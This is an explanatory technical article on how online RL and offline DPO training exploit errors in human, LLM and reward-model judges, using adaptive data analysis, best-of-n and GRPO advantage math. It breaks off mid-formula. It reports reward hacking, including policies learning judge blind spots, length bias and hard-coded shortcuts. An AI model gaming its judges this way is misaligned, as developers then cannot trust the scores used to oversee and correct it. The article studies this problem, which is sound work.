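# How online RL and offline preference training exploit a judge's errors

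## Judges, preference pairs and two ways to train on them

A large language model first learns to predict text, and its developers then train it further to make its answers more helpful, more accurate or safer. Nobody has a formula for a good answer, but people can compare two answers much more easily than they can write an ideal one, so much of this later training uses verdicts from a person or a machine on which of the model's answers are better. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into three processes: collecting the feedback, fitting a model that imitates it, and optimizing the language model against that fitted model.

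Training on a judge's verdicts rewards answers that get good verdicts, which are not always good answers. It can therefore make the model's answers worse even as their verdicts improve. How this happens depends on how the training uses the verdicts.

The judge evaluates responses. It may be a person, a second language model prompted with grading instructions, or a reward model, which is a model fitted to preference labels that gives any response a numerical score. The policy is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution that gives response $y$ probability $\pi(y\mid x)$ for a prompt $x$. The reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the model from the start of training and is used to measure how far the policy has drifted. A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label showing which one the judge preferred, with $y_w$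 denoting the winner and $y_l$ the loser.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example of a preference pair from a public dataset. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The label favors the second answer but doesn't include a reason, so it could have come from a judge who cares about correctness or one who likes long, careful-sounding replies.

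In online reinforcement learning (online RL), the current policy writes new responses, the judge scores them, an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely, and the cycle repeats. In offline preference optimization, developers collect a set of labeled pairs once and train on it without collecting new verdicts. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) distinguishes the two by whether the responses come from the current policy (online) or from a fixed sample drawn from the reference policy (offline).

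### From labels to scores

Both routes usually rest on the same model of how a judge chooses. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, supposes that each response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

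The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. To fit a reward model, developers minimize the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs, which finds the scores that make the observed labels most probable.

The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding the same number to the score of every response to a prompt changes nothing, and scores have no natural zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had to shift each reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero before they could compare the models. For the same reason, a judge can "overrate" a response only relative to other responses to the same prompt.

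### The objective behind both methods

Given a score, the usual goal is a policy that earns a high average score without straying far from the reference:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over the policy's own responses of $\log \pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that the reference seldom produces. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. Online RL optimizes the objective by sampling responses from the policy, scoring them and shifting probability toward those that score well, most often with an algorithm called PPO. Some online runs omit the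 penalty. For example, Gao and colleagues set it to zero in all their RL experiments except those that tested the penalty itself.

### From the objective to DPO

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which targets the same optimum without sampling or a separate reward model. The derivation has three steps.

The first is to solve the objective exactly. For a single prompt, define

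$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. A little rearranging shows that the objective equals $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The policy has no influence on the first part, and the second is never above zero and reaches zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the best policy. It is the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its score. With $\beta=0.1$, a lead of 0.2 in score multiplies a response's odds against its rival by $e^{2}$, or about 7.4. An undeserved lead of 0.2 has exactly the same effect, which is why small mistakes in a score can matter a great deal when $\beta$ is low.

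The second step turns the formula around and solves for the score:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it for a real language model. The third step gets rid of it. In the Bradley-Terry model only the difference between two scores for the same prompt counts, and $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels. Dropping that term and putting the policy in training in the place of $\pi^*$ leaves a score known as DPO's implicit reward:

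$$\hat r_\pi(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The DPO loss is the loss for fitting a reward model, computed with this score:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\pi(x,y_w)-\hat r_\pi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

This is an ordinary classification loss. Computing it for a pair requires the probabilities of the winner and the loser under both the policy and the reference. Training raises the policy's probability of the winner relative to that of the loser. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, treat DPO as one of a family of methods, since replacing $-\log\sigma$ with other loss functions gives methods such as IPO and SLiC.

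If $\beta=0.1$ and the trained policy gives a response ten times as often as the reference does, that response has an implicit reward of about 0.23. If the policy gives it half as often as the reference, the implicit reward is about −0.07. Every response that the reference can produce has an implicit reward, including responses that appear in none of the pairs.

The three steps of the derivation hold for any score $r$. They don't require $r$ to be the ground-truth reward, which is what Rafailov and colleagues call it. The pairs record one judge's choices, so a policy that fits them well has learned that judge's preferences.

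### Three functions and two gaps

Discussions of reward hacking (training that raises the score while quality stalls or falls) often use two functions, a true reward and a proxy. Liu and colleagues write true utility as the learned reward plus an error term. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) defines a reward error as any case where the proxy and the ground truth disagree. Two functions are enough for many purposes, but too coarse for comparing online and offline training, because they merge the judge's own mistakes with those introduced while a model was learning from the judge.

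Three functions are needed:

- $u(x,y)$, the true quality of a response, meaning whatever the developers actually want more of;
- $j(x,y)$, the judge's score;
- $\hat r(x,y)$, the score learned from the judge's labels, either by an explicit reward model or as DPO's implicit reward.

Judge error is $j-u$ and fitting error is $\hat r-j$. They add up to the total error, $\hat r-u$. When a person only picks the winner of each pair and never writes down scores, $j$ is the set of scores that would reproduce their choices under the Bradley-Terry model.

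Casper and colleagues describe a judge error in which human evaluators watched two-dimensional renderings of a robotic hand being trained to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, where it looked as if it were grasping it. Even a perfect copy of the evaluators' judgment would have repeated their mistake. Gao and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a fitting error. If longer answers really are better throughout the labeled data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better and keep rewarding length far beyond the point where the labelers would have stopped.

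Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, take the preferences of a target human population as the truth. They define a judge's discrepancy on a pair as its probability of preferring the first response minus the population's. They also write the discrepancy in log-odds, where it matches the definition above, the judge error on the first response minus the judge error on the second. The same discrepancy in log-odds can change the probability by different amounts. If people are evenly split and the judge overrates the first response by 1 in log-odds, its probability of preferring that response is 73% instead of 50%. If people already favor that response by 3 in log-odds, the same overrating raises the probability only from 95% to 98%.

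Du and colleagues also show that a calibrated judge can still overrate one kind of response and underrate another, as long as the errors cancel out. A judge is calibrated if, among all the comparisons where it reports 70%, people agree with it 70% of the time. A kind of response that the judge overrates is a blind spot.

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) separates "judgment errors", where the judge lacks the knowledge to notice a problem such as a factual mistake, from "judgment biases", where it favors features irrelevant to the task. Both count as judge error here because a policy can exploit either. Position bias is an exception because it comes from the order in which the candidates are presented, which a policy cannot exploit by writing differently. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) found in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that this order swayed their language-model judges, especially the smaller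 ones. They corrected for it by asking the judge twice, with the order reversed the second time, and averaging the results.

More labels from the same judge reduce fitting error but not judge error. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how much additional labels help. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the judge, trained much smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons, and found that the gain in quality grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence. If $K$ is large enough not to limit the gain, going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise the maximum gain by a factor of only about 1.4. "Quality" in this experiment means the large model's own score, so judge error is zero by construction. Gao and colleagues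 also measured quality by the judge's own score, and they list the mismatch between labels and what people actually intend as a further problem that their setting does not capture.

It helps to ask of any experiment what fills each of the three places.

| Experiment | Stand-in for true quality | Judge | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 6-billion-parameter reward model | the same model | smaller reward models |
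| Lee and colleagues, standard version | human raters | prompted language model | reward model |
| Lee and colleagues, direct version | human raters | prompted language model | none |
| Rafailov and colleagues | GPT-4's comparisons with human-written summaries | human labelers | implicit reward |

"Online RL" covers both of the versions that Lee and colleagues tested. In the standard version, a language model labels pairs, a reward model learns from the labels, and the policy trains against the reward model. The reward model can go what they call "stale", because it learned from the starting policy's responses and the policy changes during training. In the direct version, the language model itself grades each new response from 1 to 10 during training, so there is no reward model to add fitting error. Human raters preferred the direct version's summaries 60% of the time when both versions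 used a judge of the same size. That fits the idea that the reward model had been making the summaries worse, though the judge's task also differed, since it compared pairs in one version and graded single responses in the other. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) still uses direct grading, with rewards from a language model that reasons before it grades.

When training uses a reward model, a person or language model judges the pairs, and the reward model then judges everything the policy writes. The policy is trained on the scores of the reward model, whose error is the sum of the first judge's error and its own error in predicting that judge's choices.

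### The claim to test

A common view is that online RL can search for a judge's errors, because it keeps submitting new responses and reinforces whatever scores well. Offline training, on this view, can exploit only the errors already in its pairs, because it receives no verdicts on other responses.

The contrast between online RL and offline preference training is less sharp than it sounds. Online RL against a frozen reward model may start from the same human labels as a DPO run, and during training it queries the reward model, not the labelers. Whether a method's queries are adaptive, meaning that later queries depend on earlier answers, is a separate question from whether the method is called RL. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) places one hybrid, online preference optimization, halfway between the two approaches. It keeps the pairwise labels but refreshes the pairs from the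 current policy.

The word "only" is also ambiguous. The offline half of the claim is close to true by definition if it is about information, because a judge's mistake about a response it was never shown cannot affect the labels. If it is about behavior, it means that a DPO-trained policy will go wrong only in ways it learned from its pairs, and that does not follow. The policy must spread its probability over all possible responses, but the loss is computed on only a handful of them. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argues that DPO can end up favoring responses outside its data. Rafailov and colleagues found that as they let DPO-trained models drift further from the reference, quality first rose and then fell, much as it does in online RL, even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit.

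## When queries to a judge count as adaptive

Bassily, Smith and colleagues (2015) define adaptive queries in *More General Queries and Less Generalization Error in Adaptive Data Analysis*. An analyst asks queries $q_1,\dots,q_k$ and receives answers $a_1,\dots,a_k$. In the adaptive setting, $q_j$ may depend in any way on the earlier queries and answers, $q_1,a_1,\dots,q_{j-1},a_{j-1}$. In the non-adaptive setting, the analyst must choose all $k$ queries before seeing any answers.

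A query to a judge is a response, or a pair of responses, submitted for a verdict. Language models write by sampling, so a query is adaptive if earlier verdicts changed the probabilities from which the model sampled the new response.

Adaptivity also comes in degrees. In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) count rounds of adaptivity, the number of times an analyst uses earlier answers to choose the next batch of queries. An analyst who asks a thousand prepared questions, then uses the answers to choose a thousand more, has used one round. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) counts the batches instead, so the same analyst's total is two.

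### Finding structure in pure noise

Statisticians worked out why adaptivity matters for datasets, where an analyst can mistake a chance pattern in the sample for a fact about the population. Dwork and colleagues give an example small enough to work through by hand.

Suppose a dataset has $n$ records with $d$ attributes each, and every value is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. An analyst who doesn't know this looks for a weighted sum of the attributes with a high average, using weights whose squares add up to one. Every such sum has a population mean of zero.

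The analyst first asks whether each attribute's average in the sample is above or below zero, and records the sign $s_i$ as $+1$ or $-1$. The analyst then gives attribute $i$ the weight $s_i/\sqrt d$ and asks for the sample average of the weighted sum of the attributes.

A single attribute's sample average is never exactly zero. Its expected distance from zero is $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$. Because each weight has the same sign as the accident it multiplies, all $d$ distances count in the analyst's favor:

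$$\mathbb{E}[\text{sample average}] = d\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}} = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{\pi n}}$$

With a thousand records and a thousand attributes, this comes to about 0.80, although the true value is zero. A weighted sum chosen before anyone looked at the data would typically be within about 0.03 of zero. Even if the analyst had fixed a thousand unrelated sums in advance and reported only the best, that sum would have scored about 0.10.

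The first thousand answers were all nearly right, off by about 0.025 on average. A single round of adaptivity was enough to make the last answer badly wrong, because the analyst had built that query from the earlier errors so that they added up instead of canceling.

The same thing happens in data-science competitions on Kaggle, where contestants submit a model, see its score on a hidden test set, and submit again. Dwork and colleagues note that when the organizers rescore the best entries on an unused test set, the results often reveal significant overfitting to the original test set.

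### How many queries a sample can answer

Bassily and colleagues give the sample sizes that guarantee every answer is within $\alpha$ of the truth, ignoring constant factors. If the $k$ queries are fixed in advance, about $\log k/\alpha^2$ records are enough. The chance that any one sample average is off by more than $\alpha$ shrinks exponentially as the sample grows, so a modest increase in records allows many more queries. If each query may depend on earlier answers and the analyst gets plain sample averages, the guarantee requires about $k/\alpha^2$ records. For a million queries and a tolerance of 0.1, that is roughly 1,400 records in the first case and 100 million in the second.

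Adding a little random noise to every answer reduces the requirement to about $\sqrt k/\alpha^2$, or 100,000 records in the same example, because the noise hides chance patterns in the sample that an adaptive analyst would otherwise pick up. For a fixed $\alpha$, $n$ records can therefore support about $n^2$ adaptive queries. *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) proves that an analyst with unlimited computing power can make any deterministic method of answering fail after about $n$ queries.

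The number of records needed depends on the number of rounds as well as the number of queries. When the queries fall into $r$ rounds of adaptivity, Dwork and colleagues show that about $r\log k/\alpha^2$ records suffice. With ten rounds, the million queries need about 14,000 records. The textbook method, which collects a fresh sample whenever the answers from the old one have shaped the next questions, needs the same number.

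All of these are worst-case guarantees, so they give the amount of data that keeps every analyst safe but don't predict how far a typical analyst will go wrong.

### How far a judge resembles a dataset

A reward model is the closest match. It learns from a finite sample of a judge's choices, so its scores reflect chance patterns in that sample. For example, the labelers may have happened to prefer the reply with bullet points in most of the few pairs where that was the main difference, and the reward model might then overrate bullet points. A policy trained on the scores can learn to combine many slightly overrated features in one response, much as the analyst combined the signs. Liu and colleagues also compare the shift in what an optimized policy writes to the feedback loops of adaptive data analysis.

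RL training can query a reward model many times. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a counseling model trained against a reward model that had learned from about 30,000 pairs. The reward model scored about 102,400 responses over the run, 512 in each of 200 steps. A frozen reward model normally gives the same response the same score every time, so it also lacks the noise that would help protect it against adaptive queries.

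As with any fitting error, more labels help. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on more comparisons produced better responses and less overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models hardly improved on chance. Training on four times as many comparisons substantially improved the final quality, but making four passes over the same comparisons instead of one made no difference.

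The theorems don't carry over directly to reward models, because they are about averages over a sample, and a reward model has to extrapolate to responses unlike any in its data. *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Blanc, 2023) shows that adaptive queries stay representative if each one uses only a random subsample and returns only a few bits. A reward model's score generally meets neither condition, since it depends on everything the model has learned and is a precise number.

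Gao and colleagues also have an argument that noise cannot be the whole story. Suppose a response's score is its true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. Then each extra point of score brings, on average,

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

points of true quality. If quality and noise vary equally, half of every gain is real. The fraction is never negative, so choosing higher-scoring responses would always help a little. In their experiments quality eventually fell. They put most of the fall down to responses far from the reward model's training data, where score and quality come apart.

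The analogy is weakest for a prompted language model with a stable bias. Adaptive data analysis protects an estimate of what a much larger sample would show, and for a reward model the larger sample would be more verdicts from the same judge. So the theory addresses fitting error, $\hat r-j$, but not judge error, $j-u$. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) includes a case of pure judge error, in which a judge of mathematics answers was engineered to accept every answer that wasn't in the usual box, right or wrong. RL began to exploit this flaw at step 150, after about 300 accepted samples. Fresh verdicts from that judge would not have prevented this.

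Adaptivity still matters with such a judge because it helps training find the judge's existing bias and then sample more of whatever the judge overrates. An analyst who queries a dataset adaptively, by contrast, creates an error by fitting chance patterns in the data.

Real judges often have both kinds of error. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge prompt that its developers tuned on 15 code directories until it matched human labels exactly in 80% of cases. On the full set of 54 directories, it matched in 51.9%. A judge can therefore overfit a small sample through its prompt alone. Reward models also appear to share errors. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites earlier work in which ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking without eliminating it. Averaging several models cancels mistakes peculiar to one of them, so the errors that remain are probably shared.

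*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* also gives an example of adaptive querying without weight updates. An automatic optimizer rewrote another model's prompt based on the judge's verdicts on the results. The judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords, and the optimizer eventually surrounded every rationale with boilerplate full of them.

The textbook remedy is to collect fresh data between rounds. Gao and colleagues calculated from their fitted RL curve that collecting new labels and retraining the reward model $k$ times along the way would raise final quality by an amount proportional to $\log k$. They assumed, without testing it, that the curve's coefficients stay the same from one retraining to the next. Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model once, adding to the original data about 15,000 pairs that favored responses without the behaviors their policy had exploited. The new reward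 model was also hacked, mostly in different ways.

That result is discouraging, but it isn't a clean test of fresh labels. The new pairs came from a language model's checklist and from high scores under the old reward model, and no psychologist judged them. Any error of the old reward model that the checklist missed could have passed into the new one. Retraining also raised accuracy on held-out comparisons only from 78.48% to 78.61%.

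### Best-of-n sampling has many queries and no adaptivity

In best-of-n sampling, a policy writes $n$ responses to a prompt, the judge scores them all, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. The policy can write all $n$ responses before the judge scores any of them, so there are zero rounds of adaptivity, however large $n$ is.

Best-of-n can exploit a judge's errors even without adaptive queries, because the highest-scoring of many responses is likely to be one that the judge overrates. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) reports an earlier experiment with 25% noise in the preference labels, about the level of disagreement in real annotations. Quality got worse once $n$ went above 16.

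What best-of-n lacks is a way to move. It can return a particular response only if at least one of the $n$ draws produced it, so no response can become more than $n$ times as likely as it was before. A kind of mistake that the policy makes once in a million responses can turn up in at most one in a thousand outputs of best-of-1,000. The KL divergence from the original policy grows just as slowly. Gao and colleagues compute it as

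$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{best-of-}n}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

and *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives the same expression as an upper bound. It is about 5.9 for $n=1{,}000$ and 10.0 for $n=60{,}000$, so sixty times as many queries add only about 4.

In RL, each update starts from the policy that the previous update produced. Gao and colleagues ran both methods against the same reward models, which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Without a KL penalty, the divergence in RL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that quality followed two different curves:

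$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha'-\beta'\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$ describe the initial gain, while $\beta$ and $\beta'$, which are unrelated to the penalty coefficient in DPO, describe how quickly overoptimization reduces it. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and the RL curve at $d=e^{\alpha'/\beta'-1}$. At a given KL divergence, RL produced less improvement and less overoptimization than best-of-n.

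KL is a poor measure of how strongly two different methods have optimized against a judge, because a policy can drift in ways unrelated to the score. The KL comparison therefore does not show that RL was the safer method. When Gao and colleagues plotted quality against the reward model's score, the two methods looked much more alike. RL started with a larger gap between score and quality but reached a higher peak in quality. Adaptive querying let training go much further from the starting policy, but it did not clearly harm quality more per point of score.

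These experiments used models from the GPT-3 generation, and their fitted coefficients are mainly of historical interest, but the rise and fall they found still occurs. In Baldo and colleagues' counseling run, the reward model's score rose throughout all 200 steps, while the policy's score on an outside benchmark of mental-health conversations peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37.

### From one batch of pairs to new pairs at every step

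The same definition distinguishes the variants of DPO. In basic DPO, the judge provides all the labels before training begins. No verdict influences which responses the judge evaluates, so there are zero rounds of adaptivity.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the policy DPO produces corresponds to the analyst's final set of weights, which also came from a batch of queries fixed in advance. Those weights would have been just as worthless if the analyst had never asked for the last average.

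Repeating DPO on the same pairs doesn't make it adaptive either. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) tested a variant that updated the reference policy after each iteration but kept the same pairs. On prompts unlike the training data, it did worse than the full method, which improved the responses between iterations. The variant used one batch of data throughout, so it got no feedback from a judge on its later responses.

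In iterative DPO, the trained policy writes new responses, the judge labels them, and training resumes. Each batch of verdicts after the first adds a round of adaptive queries. If the batches come often enough, this becomes online DPO, in which the current policy writes new pairs for every update. *Humanline* (2025) describes a version with somewhat larger batches. In each round, the policy writes eight responses to each of 1,024 prompts, a reward model scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to a prompt become a pair if their scores differ by more than 0.01. The researchers also had an offline dataset made in nearly the same way, with the same reward model and prompts, so they could compare offline and online training directly.

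Policy-gradient RL, the family that includes PPO, uses the verdicts differently. In GRPO, a common version, the policy writes a group of responses to one prompt, and the update makes those with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. The queries are adaptive because, as in online DPO, the updated policy writes the next group. But Baldo and colleagues ran generation and training at the same time and accepted responses from policies up to eight steps old, so the latest verdicts could take a few steps to affect the responses sent to the judge.

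| Procedure | What writes the responses for the judge | Rounds of adaptivity |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | one fixed policy | 0 |
| DPO on one batch of pairs | the reference policy | 0 |
| DPO repeated on the same pairs | the reference policy | 0 |
| Iterative DPO with $k$ batches | the policy trained on the previous batches | $k-1$ |
| Semi-online DPO, $T$ updates | a copy of the policy, refreshed every $s$ updates | about $T/s-1$ |
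| Online DPO, $T$ updates | the current policy | $T-1$ |
| Policy-gradient RL, $T$ updates | the current policy or a slightly older copy | up to $T-1$ |

DPO appears in five of the seven rows with the same loss function, but its rounds of adaptivity range from none at all to a new round for almost every update. The count depends on how often the judge's new verdicts influence the samples generated next.

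Choosing a checkpoint can add a round that the table leaves out. If developers save several versions of a DPO-trained policy, have the judge score new responses from each and keep the best version, the judge is scoring responses that its earlier verdicts helped shape. This is far less adaptive than an RL run, but a strictly non-adaptive procedure could not include it.

### One loss on four schedules

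Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied how often they updated the model that generates training responses. They started every run from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used a separate copy of it to generate responses. After every $s$ training updates, they synchronized the copy with the policy in training. Setting $s=\infty$ gives offline DPO, since all the responses come from the starting model, and $s=1$ gives online DPO. They also ran DPO with $s$ set to 100, 10 and 5, and GRPO with $s=1$ only.

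The experiments covered two tasks. On mathematics problems, the judge was a program that compared the model's answer with a reference answer. On open-ended requests from real users, the judge was Athene-RM-8B, a reward model with 8 billion parameters. For these requests, DPO used pairs made from the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, while GRPO used the scores themselves.

| Training | $s$ | Math500 accuracy | AlpacaEval win rate, GPT-4-1106 judging | ArenaHard score, GPT-4o judging |
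|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 47.4% | 27.3% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | ∞ | 53.7% | 53.2% | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9% | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2% | 81.6% | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | 78.7% | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7% | 83.1% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1% | 75.2% | 54.3 |

The first column of results comes from training on mathematics, a different run from the training on user requests behind the second and third columns. AlpacaEval and ArenaHard are sets of open-ended requests, and a language model compares the answers to them.

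The schedule affected the scores more than the choice of loss did. Moving from offline to online DPO raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 30 points and the ArenaHard score by 12. Replacing online DPO with GRPO lowered the AlpacaEval win rate by 8 points and raised the ArenaHard score by 4. Full adaptivity wasn't necessary in mathematics, where refreshing the copy of the model that generates responses every hundred updates worked as well as refreshing it after every update.

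The choice of loss limited which schedules the researchers could try. DPO doesn't depend on how its responses were generated, so it can learn from those of an outdated copy of the policy. The researchers saw no comparable justification for GRPO and ran it only on fresh samples. But with $s=100$, DPO was too unstable to use on the open-ended requests, where a hundred updates amounted to about three passes over the prompts.

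The experiment was designed to measure performance, so it is weaker evidence about judge error. Language models scored both open-ended benchmarks, and they may give high scores to some of the same features as Athene-RM-8B does. Online DPO on user requests alone cut Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%, even as scores on the open-ended benchmarks rose. The drop could come from exploitation of the reward model or from lost skill at a task the run didn't include.

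The one error the researchers identified was that Athene-RM-8B favored long answers. In the online and semi-online runs, responses generally grew longer as training went on, which Lanchantin and colleagues describe as the model hacking the reward model's length bias. They chose checkpoints by a length-adjusted score, and the AlpacaEval win rates also correct for length. The hacking occurred with DPO's loss, so exploiting a judge online does not require a policy-gradient method. Earlier work had found that offline training also tends to lengthen answers, so we cannot tell from the growth alone how much adaptive querying contributed.

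## How online RL finds and reinforces a judge's error

Online RL finds a judge's errors even though no part of it looks for them. Each update reinforces the responses that scored well, and an undeserved reward has the same effect as a deserved one. A simple example of a judge is a language model that checks the final answer to a math problem against an answer key, giving a reward of 1 if it accepts the response and 0 if it rejects it.

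### The loop

Suppose the judge has a blind spot for responses that assert they are correct without giving an answer. Each training step then has four parts:

1. The current policy writes several responses to each prompt in a batch. Now and then, one of them follows the flawed pattern.
2. The judge accepts some of the flawed responses, which earn the same reward as a correct solution.
3. The training algorithm compares each reward with the average for the same prompt. The difference, usually rescaled, is the response's advantage.
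4. An update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

The updated policy generates the next batch, which contains the pattern a little more often. The judge accepts more examples of it, so the next update has more of them to reinforce.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, write the update as

$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\hat A_g\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_g\mid x)$$

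where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\eta$ for the size of the step, $G$ for the number of responses to the prompt and $\hat A_g$ for the advantage of response $y_g$. True quality appears nowhere in the formula. It affects training only through the judge's verdicts.

A model uses the same weights to respond to every prompt, so reinforcing a pattern on one problem can make it more common on others. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) describes a simulator of this spread, built from real runs in which small models learned to solve programming problems. On each of the three problems with the largest estimated effect on the rest, the model had used crude shortcuts, such as hard-coded outputs.

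Rad and colleagues compare the loop to natural selection, which biologists often model with the replicator equation:

$$\dot p_i=p_i\,(f_i-\bar f)$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of responses that follow pattern $i$, $\dot p_i$ is the rate at which that share changes, $f_i$ is the pattern's fitness, and $\bar f$ is the average fitness of all responses. In training, fitness corresponds to the pattern's average advantage. A pattern spreads only while its fitness is above average. Its growth also depends on its current share, so it starts slowly and speeds up. A pattern that the policy never samples cannot spread.

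Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) shows this growth in a deliberately simple case. The company trained a model with one billion parameters to write short texts under formatting rules, and added a hidden reward for using the word "silver". The word stayed rare at first, but then the share of responses containing it rose from nearly zero to about half over about 20 steps. It kept rising until almost every response earned the hidden reward. After that, the hidden reward could no longer drive the updates, because responses no longer differed in whether they earned it.

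### Exposure

How soon a pattern takes off depends on how often it earns a reward at the start. Lyu, Zhao and Qin, in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, call this rate the pattern's exposure:

$$\text{exposure}=N\times\text{propensity}\times\text{false-positive rate}$$

$N$ is the number of responses per training step. The propensity is how often the policy produces the pattern, and the false-positive rate is how often the judge accepts wrong responses that follow that pattern.

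In a run with 256 responses per step, a pattern that the policy produces 2% of the time appears about five times per step. If the judge wrongly accepts it 60% of the time, it earns about 3.1 rewards per step. The judge wrongly accepts a second pattern 90% of the time, but the policy produces it only 0.5% of the time, so it earns about 1.2 rewards per step. An audit of the judge alone would rank the second pattern as the more serious flaw. But if each pattern needed 400 rewards to become established, and neither became more common in the meantime, the first would reach that total after about 130 steps and the second after about 350.

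### How much each reward counts

Exposure counts all rewards equally, but GRPO does not. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the judge accepts a fraction $q$ of the eight responses to a prompt. The average reward is then $q$, so an accepted response is $1-q$ above the average and a rejected one is $q$ below it. The sample standard deviation is $\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}$. Dividing by it gives

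$$A_{\text{accepted}}=\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}},\qquad A_{\text{rejected}}=-\sqrt{\frac{7q}{8(1-q)}}$$

*SPPO* (2026) derives the same result for large groups, where the factor of 7/8 approaches 1.

| Accepted responses out of 8 | Advantage of each accepted response | Advantage of each rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 6 | 0.54 | −1.62 |
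| 7 | 0.35 | −2.47 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

An accepted exploit therefore gets the largest advantage on prompts where few other responses are accepted. Its advantage is about 1.9 at an acceptance rate of 0.2, which is typical of hard prompts, and about 0.7 at a rate of 0.65, which is typical of easy ones.

The judge will also reject the flawed pattern some of the time. Averaged over both outcomes, a pattern with false-positive rate $f$ has an expected advantage of

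$$\sqrt{\tfrac{7}{8}}\;\frac{f-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

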